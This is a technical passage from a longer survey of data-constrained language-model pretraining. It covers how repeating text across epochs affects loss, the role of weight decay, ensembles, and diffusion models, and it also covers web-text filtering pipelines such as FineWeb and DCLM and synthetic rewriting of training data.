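Each extra epoch lowers the loss from limited text by less than the one before, but adds the same amount to the penalty. After about eight epochs, the penalty grows faster than the loss from limited text shrinks, and by 16 epochs the total loss is back to where it was at four. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the penalty is four times as large and the best number of epochs is about three.

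To fit the law, the group trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. Among the runs with repeated text, the effective-data formula explains 58% of the variation in loss, while the simplest penalty explains 95%. A version with four fitted constants explains 99%, and in that version doubling the number of repeats more than doubles the damage. The penalty also fits Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs better than their own formula does.

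### Larger models or more epochs

A developer with spare compute and no new text can train a larger model, train for more epochs, or do both. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing the number of epochs faster than model size. Their full formula discounts repeated tokens and also any parameters beyond the number that the Chinchilla law would choose for the unique text. The constant for extra parameters is 5.31, about a third of the constant for repeated tokens, so extra parameters lose their value sooner.

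Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested this advice by training two models with equal compute on the same 25 billion unique tokens. The journal version of their paper (2025) reports a loss of 2.359 for a model with 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs, and 2.376 for one with 8.7 billion parameters trained for 7.1 epochs.

Based on their four-constant law, Lovelace and colleagues instead recommend a larger model and fewer epochs beyond a certain amount of compute. They tested the law by training the model that each of three laws gave as best for the same text and compute. The table gives the results as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

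| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Effective data and parameters | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Overfitting penalty | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
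| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | Effective data and parameters | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | Overfitting penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Effective data and parameters | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The model chosen using the penalty law was the best every time. With 500 million unique tokens, doubling the compute improved that model but made the models chosen using the other two laws worse.

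The group traces the disagreement to the basic Chinchilla constants in the earlier analysis, which Muennighoff and colleagues took from data points published by Hoffmann and colleagues, not from their own experiments. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' single-epoch runs, which involve no repetition, while constants fitted to those runs explain 99%. With the refitted constants, the discount on extra parameters nearly disappears, and the old formula also gives a larger optimal model size.

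This corrects the formula but does not overturn the direct comparison at 25 billion tokens, in which the smaller model won by 0.7%. Both results may be right under the conditions each group tested. The winning model in the earlier test had about 0.25 parameters per unique token, while the 2.2-billion-parameter model in the last row of the table had 4.4.

The training settings may also affect the advice. Lovelace and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, for every model. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that keeping such settings the same across model sizes leads to suboptimal recommendations.

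### The plateau for ever larger models

The most important training setting when text is repeated appears to be weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if many examples keep pushing it away from zero, which makes the model less likely to memorise single pages. Methods that limit overfitting, such as weight decay, are called regularization.

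Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant P by about 70%. Stronger weight decay makes a model worse if it sees each token only once, but better if it repeats the text enough. With 250 million unique tokens, 10¹⁹ operations and a weight decay of 0.1, the recommended model had 3 billion parameters, trained for two epochs and reached a perplexity of 23.13. With a weight decay of 1.0, the recommended model had 1 billion parameters, trained for six epochs and reached a perplexity of 20.34. The number of useful epochs therefore depends on the training method as well as the text.

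Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become on a fixed set of 200 million tokens if compute were free. With the usual weight decay, the best loss was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The group then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together for each model size. The larger models worked best with a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, and the loss now fell steadily as models grew:

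L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Here N is in billions of parameters. The formula estimates that the gains from such undertraining end at a loss of 3.43. At 1.4 billion parameters, the model's loss is already within 0.04 of that limit, and doubling the model's size would lower the loss by only 0.02. The estimate rests on four model sizes, but repeating the experiment with different random starting points changed the limit by at most 0.02.

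Reaching the plateau takes a lot of compute. At the Chinchilla ratio, a model trained on 200 million tokens would have 10 million parameters and take 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations to train. Training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the same tokens for eight epochs takes 1.3 × 10¹⁹, about 1,100 times as many. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a developer that had just run out of new text would need four to five years to increase its compute that much.

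### Several models instead of one

Kim and colleagues got below the plateau with ensembles. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. The models start from different random parameters and see the text in a different order, so they may learn different patterns. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

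To express the gains as an amount of text, the group calculated how much the standard method, with its usual weight decay, would need to reach the same loss.

| Method on 200 million tokens | Basis | Text the standard method would need |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | Trained | 2.09 times as much |
| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay | Extrapolated | 2.29 times as much |
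| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | Trained | 3.75 times as much |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size | Extrapolated | 5.17 times as much |

The paper's headline figure, 5.17, is the limit of a curve fitted to the limits of other curves. The best result from models the group actually trained is 3.75.

Ensembles also take more computation to use, because every member has to process every request. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, removes most of this extra computation. The group had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained directly, so distillation kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. Distillation doesn't reduce the computation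 needed for training, since the developer must still train the ensemble first. It also relies on model-written text, so this gain does not come from repetition alone.

The methods also helped an existing model learn mathematics. The group continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token set of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained on the full set averaged 39.2%. The comparison gave the ensemble an advantage, because only its members used smaller training batches, which raised scores substantially.

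The group also tested datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens and expects the advantage to persist with more text. Even if a fivefold saving held for the whole web, it would delay full use of its text by less than two years at 2.4-fold annual growth.

### Diffusion models and repeated text

Another proposal is to change the kind of model. Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict the next token. A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens from the visible text on both sides. It generates text by starting with a fully hidden passage and filling it in step by step. Training hides different tokens in each epoch, so a repeated page gives the model a new set of tokens to predict.

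*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the effective-data formula to compare diffusion and autoregressive models, and concludes that diffusion models learn more from repeated text. But they are at a disadvantage when text is plentiful. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need two to five times as much data as autoregressive models for the same compute if each token appears only once.

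Extrapolating from smaller runs, Ni and colleagues also predict that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could train on 1 trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs before its loss began to rise. Such a run would take 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the estimated compute for Llama 4 Behemoth. The prediction covers only when repetition becomes harmful, and the last several hundred epochs before then might improve the model very little.

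In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) suspected that the autoregressive models in these comparisons had overfitted. Earlier studies had used the usual weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. Xu and colleagues trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens, first with that weight decay and then with a much stronger one.

| Model | Loss with usual weight decay | Loss with strong weight decay |
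|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a clear lead of 0.28 over the autoregressive model. Strong weight decay improved both models and removed the lead. The two kinds of model also had similar losses at 140 million and 664 million parameters. Xu and colleagues conclude that weak regularization of the autoregressive models explains most of the reported gap.

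The last column does not show that autoregressive models are better. A diffusion model's reported loss is an upper bound on its true loss, which may be lower than 3.48. The group also tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs for the autoregressive model, but reused the same weight decay for the diffusion model without tuning it. Still, the experiment removes most of the evidence that diffusion models have a special advantage on repeated text.

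Hiding tokens seems to help a little in its own right. In masked-input regularization, an ordinary autoregressive model trains on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and predicts the next token in both versions. Adding this method to strong weight decay lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss from 3.347 to 3.317. The researchers estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, though it requires more compute per step.

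The effect on practical tasks is less certain. The largest gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. Guessing would score about 50%, so this is weak evidence of better reading comprehension.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

These experiments are far smaller than commercial training runs. Xu and colleagues used at most 400 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues used at most 800 million in the repeated runs on which they based their law, and Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion when training from scratch. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, more than 20,000 times the largest of these amounts. Muennighoff and colleagues used 44 billion unique tokens in their four-epoch comparison, but Qwen3's total is still about 800 times larger.

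Formulas that give similar results on small runs can give very different ones at much larger scales. Consider a model with 5 trillion parameters that makes four passes over 100 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. The simplest formula from Lovelace and colleagues gives a loss penalty of 0.023 × 3 × 0.05, or about 0.003. Their four-constant version gives 0.27, nearly 80 times as much. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, training on 400 trillion new tokens instead of 100 trillion would lower the loss by 0.006. Repetition would therefore help slightly under the first formula and be very harmful under the second. Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm that their constants hold at the scale of the largest models.

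The run with 44 billion unique tokens allows a rough check of the two penalties. For that run, the simplest penalty predicts extra loss of 0.014 and the four-constant version predicts 0.038. Muennighoff and colleagues measured about 0.01, which is closer to the simplest penalty's prediction, although the two groups used different text and tokenizers. About four epochs therefore seem safe at tens of billions of tokens. No published experiment described here tests this at tens of trillions.

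For some languages, the small experiments already match the amount of text available. Muennighoff and colleagues note that 100 million tokens is a realistic amount of filtered web text for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. Developers of models for such languages have much more compute than text, so they can use strong weight decay and ensembles now. Developers of the largest general models need these methods less, because the biggest disclosed training set is only about a third of the estimated distinct text. If they run short, they can also have a model rewrite the text instead of repeating it word for word.

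## Filtering web text and scoring its quality with models

How often a developer has to repeat text in training depends partly on how much web text it discards beforehand. The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues counts 10 to 40% of web text as usable. Some public filters keep only about 2%, and if models needed filters that strict, usable text would be far scarcer than the forecast assumes.

### Defining quality by its effect

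In this research, text A has higher quality than text B if a model trained on A reaches a lower loss or a higher test score than an identical model trained with the same compute on B. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used this definition to build FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. To judge a filter, they trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens of text, with and without that filter applied, and compared the average scores on eight tests. They trained two models on each version so that the result would not depend on a single sample of the text.

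Which filtered dataset is better depends on the task. Penedo and colleagues also released FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that contains mostly educational pages. Models trained on the subset did better on exam questions and at predicting Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, while models trained on all of FineWeb were better at predicting Reddit threads and tweets in African American English. FineWeb-Edu is therefore a better choice for training a science tutor, but it may be worse for a program that has to follow casual conversation.

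People's judgements of document quality had limited value for picking good training data in *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024). In this benchmark, researchers filter the same pool of 240 trillion tokens and train models with the same recipe, so that only the choice of text differs.

### The cleaning pipeline in order

**Text extraction.** A crawler saves a web page as HTML code, and a program has to separate the article from the menus and cookie notices. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but they retain much of this clutter. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on these files and on text from two dedicated extraction programs. Their main measure, CORE, is the average score on 22 tests, each rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Models trained on the ready-made files scored 20.7, and those trained on text from the two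 programs scored 24.1 and 24.5.

**Language identification.** A small classifier estimates how likely a page is to be in English, and FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that a similar filter kept 28.2% of the tokens in a random sample of the DataComp-LM pool.

Simple rule-based filters catch pages that do not look like prose. Mohri and colleagues found that a rule against repeated lines and phrases left 45.3% of the raw tokens when they applied it alone. A rule requiring a page to contain at least two of eight common English words, such as "the" and "of", left 50.4%. If the language filter and these two rules worked independently, they would leave about 6%. But 13% survived the whole set of rules from RefinedWeb, a 2023 web dataset, which includes all three and several more, so many bad pages must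 fail several tests at once.

Penedo and colleagues chose their own rules by comparing more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse version of the same crawl. The three rules that helped most drop pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation, at least 10% of characters are in duplicated lines, or at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, they removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%. The group rejected a stricter punctuation rule from C4 because it alone removed around 30% of tokens, even though it gave the largest single gain on one test.

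**Removal of duplicates.** Exact copies are easy to find, but many pages differ from each other only in a date or an advertisement. FineWeb's method, MinHash, breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 short fingerprints from them. The chance that two pages share a given fingerprint equals s, the share of their combined runs that appear in both. Penedo and colleagues sorted the fingerprints into 14 groups of eight and counted two pages as duplicates if every fingerprint in at least one group matched. The chance of this is

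1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The formula gives 77% for pages that share three quarters of their runs, but only 5% for pages that share half.

Removing more duplicates did not always help. Common Crawl publishes its archive as a series of snapshots, and Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96, starting with the newest. A model trained on the remaining 4 trillion tokens was hardly better than one trained with the duplicates. In a snapshot from 2013, the procedure had removed about 90% of the text. A model trained on the removed text was better than one trained on the surviving text, which contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online for years and appear in many snapshots, while junk pages disappear. The group therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot.

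Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found the same pattern in the filtered DataComp-LM data. They kept one copy of each page that had at least seven near-copies, which discarded more than 96% of the documents. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining pages scored 45.8 on CORE, compared with 44.4 when trained on a uniform random sample and 34.1 when trained on a sample that left groups of copies intact. Many copies are thus a sign of a good page, but training on all of them is harmful.

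**Removal of test questions.** If a test question and its answer are on the web, a model may score well by remembering them. Li and colleagues searched their filtered data for MMLU exam questions that appeared with at least one of their answer options, deleted the matching text and trained a new model. It scored 52.7% on MMLU, up from 51.8% before the deletion. Scores also did not fall after the same check on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage. Verbatim copies of the questions therefore do not explain the good results, although this search could miss a reworded question.

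**Quality classifier.** The last step scores the remaining pages with a model and keeps those that score highest. In FineWeb-Edu, this step removes a much larger share of the text it receives than the two earlier steps do.

| Stage in FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu | Tokens left | Share removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, English filter and first rules | 36 trillion | Not reported |
| Removal of duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion | 44% |
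| Rules from C4 and three new rules | 15 trillion | 25% |
| Classifier for educational value | 1.3 trillion | 91% |

### How FineWeb-Edu scores 15 trillion tokens

A large model can judge whether a page is educational, but running it over the whole web takes a lot of compute. At two operations per parameter per token, running Llama 3-70B over 15 trillion tokens would take 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a quarter of the compute Meta used to train it.

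Penedo and colleagues avoided most of this computation by having the large model score only 460,000 pages. They prompted it to rate each page from 0 to 5, adding points one criterion at a time, and to focus on knowledge at the level of primary and middle school. Without that focus, the model might have favoured highly technical pages such as abstracts of scientific papers.

The group then trained a much smaller model to imitate these scores. An existing program turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a linear formula turns the list into a score. The group fitted the formula on 410,000 of the scored pages and tested it on the other 50,000. When pages scoring at least 3 counted as educational, the small model reached an F1 score of 82%. F1 is high only when the small model selects most of the pages that the large model rated as educational and few others. Scoring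 all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of H100 chip time.

Keeping pages with a score of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. To measure the benefit, the group trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Training on FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, where guessing gives 25%. The score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next best public dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion.

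The threshold was a compromise between scores on tests of knowledge and scores on tests such as HellaSwag. The experiment did not measure the main drawback of strict filtering, which is that it can leave too little text to train a model without repetition. The model trained on 350 billion tokens, only about a quarter of FineWeb-Edu, so it never had to repeat any text.

### Other ways to choose the best pages

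DataComp-LM's classifier is even simpler, a fastText model that classifies a page from the words and short word sequences it contains. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and half were random web pages. The team then used it to keep the 10% of pages that most resembled the good examples.

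The group compared this classifier with several more elaborate methods, again using models with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Method for choosing pages | CORE score |
|---|---|
| RefinedWeb's rules only | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages link to most | 26.1 |
| A language model's opinion on whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Pages that a small language model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

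The examples of good text mattered more than the classifier's design. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 when the good examples were the instructions and explanations, and 35.7 when they were Wikipedia articles. This is probably because many of the tests consist of questions, and pages that explain things resemble good answers more than encyclopedia entries do.

The result, DCLM-Baseline, contains 3.8 trillion tokens. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on about 280 billion tokens each. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. The difference cannot be attributed entirely to the classifiers, because the datasets also differ in their earlier cleaning steps. Adding books, Wikipedia and scientific papers improved models trained on weaker web datasets but lowered the CORE score of models trained on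 DCLM-Baseline from 31.1 to 29.9. This supports the decision by Villalobos and colleagues to stop treating such sources as a separate limit.

A filter that relies on one classifier keeps only the kinds of page that classifier scores highly. A page that explains tax law in a friendly question-and-answer style might score well with DataComp-LM's classifier and badly with one designed to find school material. For its dataset *Nemotron-CC* (2024), NVIDIA combined several classifiers, which it has released along with its recipes. Keeping every page that at least one classifier rates highly gives a larger and more varied selection than any single classifier would. This helps when text is scarce, although each extra classifier can also add its own mistakes.

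All these classifiers measure quality indirectly, by resemblance to text that someone considers good. Measuring it directly would mean training a model with and without each page, which is impossible for billions of pages. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. Their method, BETR, ranks pages by their similarity to the tests the developer wants the model to do well on. They then train models to measure the effect of each cut-off in the ranking. BETR makes explicit which tasks the pages are chosen for, but it does not measure the effect of any single page. It could also improve a model on the chosen tests without improving it on other tasks.

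### The cost in distinct text

DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%. At that rate, the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web would provide about 8 trillion usable tokens, compared with roughly 100 trillion in the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, developers would reach the limit nearly three years sooner than in that forecast. Meta already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the 8 trillion estimated here, so it must have filtered less strictly, repeated text or drawn on other sources.

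Even these totals overstate the amount of distinct text. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a version of DCLM-Baseline built from a small part of the crawl, and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many files. The full dataset may therefore contain well under a trillion distinct tokens.

The two published versions of FineWeb-Edu show what a developer gains and loses by filtering strictly. The strict version keeps pages that score at least 3. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that the looser version, with a threshold of 2, has 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many as the strict one. The table applies Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for the value of repeated text. The last column shows how much more a new token from the strict version must be worth, on average, than one from the loose version for the two to break even.

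| Total training tokens | Passes over strict version | Passes over loose version | Strict version, in new tokens | Loose version, in new tokens | Break-even value of a strict token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 trillion | 4.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 trillion | 5.4 trillion | 1.1 |
| 15 trillion | 11.5 | 2.8 | 11.2 trillion | 14.5 trillion | 1.3 |
| 36 trillion | 27.7 | 6.7 | 17.8 trillion | 31.0 trillion | 1.7 |
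| 100 trillion | 76.9 | 18.5 | 21.2 trillion | 61.9 trillion | 2.9 |

A training run of 5.4 trillion tokens should use the strict version if its text is at least 8% more valuable than the looser version's. For a run the size of Qwen3's, it would have to be 74% more valuable. School-style text may well be that much more valuable for exam questions but less valuable for casual conversation, so two developers with the same compute could sensibly choose different thresholds. The calculation overstates the case for the strict version because the formula leaves out the harm from overfitting.

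Higher-quality text does not seem to allow more repetition before a model overfits. Lovelace and colleagues reran their experiments on FineWeb-Edu and found that overfitting began after about as many passes as on ordinary FineWeb. Fang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with three other datasets.

Still, strict filtering can give better results even when the filtered text is repeated many times. Fang and colleagues compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over the RefinedWeb-style text it was selected from, which is ten times as large. DCLM-Baseline did better at every compute budget they tested, as long as they raised weight decay, the setting that limits memorisation. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave a score of 48.9 out of 100 with the usual weight decay and 52.3 with twice as much.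 A single pass over ten times as much text of equal quality gave 55.0. The advantage of strict filtering disappeared in some runs where the filtered text had fewer distinct tokens than the Chinchilla rule calls for.

A developer can also avoid choosing a single cut-off by repeating the best pages more often than the mediocre ones. In a test where distinct text was limited, Fang and colleagues included up to five copies of each page, depending on its quality score. The resulting model had a CORE score of 41.2, compared with 40.4 when the model saw each selected page about three times. The gain is small, but this method keeps pages that a strict threshold would discard.

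### Looser filters for larger budgets

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the best filtering threshold depends on the amount of compute used for training. They trained models to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter kept the best 10%. When the models trained on a total of 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million, when a model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pool gave better results.

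Their explanation is that good data starts out more useful but loses its value as the model repeats it. They describe the usefulness of a group of examples by a number b, which determines how quickly the error falls as training continues. After k repeats, it has shrunk to

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the number of repeats that halves the usefulness. The magnitude of b started at 0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and at about 0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. After four passes, the best tenth was less useful than new examples from the fourth-best tenth. The best selection was therefore the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs.

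The thresholds from image-caption data do not carry over to language models, because captions are not prose and image models commonly train for 30 to 40 epochs. Mizrahi and colleagues tested whether the best threshold for text also depends on compute by training language models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of pages in Nemotron-CC. The top 3% was best at small compute budgets, and looser and looser filters overtook it as compute grew. These models saw each page only once, so the loss of value from repeating data cannot be the reason. They suggest that larger models can learn from noisier text. When they kept the model size fixed and only trained for longer, the best threshold loosened much more slowly.

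*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports similar experiments with a standard quality classifier but finds no clear trend after allowing for random variation between runs. It attributes the disagreement with Mizrahi and colleagues to their use of extrapolation.

Mohri and colleagues compared filtered web text with unfiltered text. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of several sizes on the raw sample and on each filtered version until more training stopped helping. Models with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw sample. Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did better on the raw sample than on any filtered version, including the one made with DCLM-Baseline's filter. The group measured average loss on three cleaner datasets, so the raw sample's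 advantage was not simply a result of testing on similarly unfiltered text.

Even adding documents made of random letters did the large models little harm. Adding web pages with their words in random order improved the results of a model with 330 million parameters, perhaps because a scrambled sentence about Paris still places "Paris" near "France". Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model as an explanation. In it, a model with room for only a few patterns learns the strongest ones, so junk can displace something useful, while a model with room for every pattern can learn them all separately and loses nothing.

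Training on raw text takes a great deal of compute to outperform training on filtered text, and the requirement grows with the amount of text. With 1 billion parameters, a model trained on raw text needed about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens to overtake one trained on the output of RefinedWeb's filter, three passes over 2 billion tokens, and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering would stop helping at around 10³⁰ operations. One version of the estimate assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, so a run of that size would train a model with 17 trillion parameters on 10¹⁶ tokens, or about 42 passes over the whole pool. The researchers put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

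These results conflict less with those of Fang and colleagues than the paper's title suggests. Using limited compute, Fang and colleagues compared training repeatedly on a strictly filtered dataset with training once on a loosely filtered one. They expect the loosely filtered dataset to work better when text is much scarcer than compute. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate across more than four orders of magnitude in the amount of text, so the figure of 10³⁰ is only a rough guide. Filtering still helps at the compute budgets developers have now.

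If the best filter loosens as compute grows, the usable stock of text grows too. A developer with enough compute could eventually use all 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web instead of the fifth that Villalobos and colleagues count in their central estimate. If training sets kept growing at their past rate, the larger stock would last less than two years longer.

### Good text that filters discard

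Filters remove text that looks unusual, even when it is good. A rule against short lines removes menus, but can also remove poems, song lyrics and tables. FineWeb adopted C4's rule against curly brackets, which was meant to remove stray computer code. The rule removes 2.8% of tokens, probably including some good programming tutorials.

The educational classifier changes the mix of subjects in the training data. Penedo and colleagues compared samples from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and found that the classifier greatly increased the share of pages about education, history and politics and reduced the share about business, law, entertainment and travel. It might well filter out the guidebook page on Lima from the start of this discussion, even though that page is what a user planning a trip needs.

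Filtering can also remove text in some dialects, for a similar reason. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu were worse at predicting tweets in African American English, as well as posts from 4chan and Gab, two sites known for extremist content. A classifier that favors school-like writing can give low scores both to abusive posts and to friendly posts in a dialect that textbooks rarely use.

A classifier that judges style can also miss well-written pages with false claims. Mohri and colleagues expect such pages to damage a model more than gibberish does, because the model learns the false claims. They had a language model check web pages related to exam questions in four subjects, and pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. The sample was small and covered mostly uncontroversial facts, and the ratio could be much worse for topics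 that attract conspiracy theories.

Developers choose filters by test scores, so they may not notice when a filter removes something useful. Fang and colleagues warn that filtering could remove knowledge or abilities that none of their tests measure. Most of the tests here are in English, and a filter can discard all text in other languages without lowering scores on those tests.

Losing text to filters is more serious for languages that have little of it. A developer who applied a classifier as strict as FineWeb-Edu's to 100 million tokens of Basque would have about 9 million left, roughly the length of 70 novels. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cautions against removing text in such languages only because it looks repetitive.

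## Having models rewrite existing text

The fourth premise of the scarcity argument is that nothing can substitute for new human text. One possible substitute is synthetic data, which is training text that a model writes. A model can write from a prompt alone, such as a request for a textbook chapter on photosynthesis, in which case all the content comes from what the model learned in training. It can also rewrite an existing document, which supplies the content. Rewriting can therefore produce more training text from the same human documents, but it cannot replace them.

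### What a rewrite can add

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what changes when a model turns a web page into questions and answers, even though the facts were already on the page. One source is a caption about engineered "predator" bacteria, which release a chemical that activates a suicide gene in their prey rather than eating it. A model with 837 million parameters rewrote the caption as a table, followed by a question and an answer.

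Most of the facts in the table come from the caption. The wording is partly new, and so is the emphasis, because the question is specifically about the suicide gene. The answer also wrongly describes bacteria that "both eat prey cells and release a chemical".

A model that rewrites text can also draw on what it learned in training. When SmolLM2, a small open model from the AI company Hugging Face, rewrote a dictionary entry on acoustics as a table, it defined physics as the scientific study of motion, a definition that is not in the entry.

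If new wording and emphasis are enough to make rewrites useful for training, any developer can rewrite its own text with its own model. If the benefit comes instead from the rewriter's knowledge, training on rewrites is a form of distillation, and the developer of the most capable model has no better model to distill from.

### Textbooks written from a prompt

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known example of training on text generated from prompts alone. Their developers used GPT-3.5 to write billions of tokens of textbook-like material, and small models trained on it matched larger ones on some tests. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, doubt that these scores show textbooks to be better training text. The developers disclosed little about how they generated the material. If they chose topics close to those in the tests, scores would rise even if the writing was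 no better than a good web page. The method is also expensive, because the model that writes the textbooks has to be large enough to store the facts.

Cosmopedia, a similar open dataset of model-written textbooks and stories, has done less well. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained identical models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens from different datasets and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests. The model trained on Cosmopedia scored 10.3 out of 100, compared with 11.8 for the one trained on FineWeb's most educational pages and 13.8 for the one trained on DCLM-Baseline. This result does not settle the question about phi, because Cosmopedia was made with a different model and different prompts from phi's data.

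### Rewriting the web in other styles

Maini and colleagues instead had Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rewrite ordinary web text from C4 in four styles: language simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, and a conversation of questions and answers. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model often lost information when rewriting longer ones. They then trained models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, so that the models would still learn to handle typos and other noise.

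Their largest models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, counting repeats. With 85 billion distinct tokens of C4, the average score on eight tests of general understanding was 47.4%. More web text barely changed the score, which was 47.3% with twice as much C4 and 47.5% with 320 billion tokens from RefinedWeb. Adding rewrites of the original 85 billion tokens raised it to 49.4%, but about 40% of that gain came from a single test, TruthfulQA. Training on rewrites also made the models slightly worse at predicting unseen C4 text.

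Developers soon applied the method on a much larger scale. For *Nemotron-CC*, NVIDIA used five prompts to rephrase two trillion tokens as Wikipedia-style prose, question-and-answer pairs, condensed versions, textbook-like passages or lists of facts.

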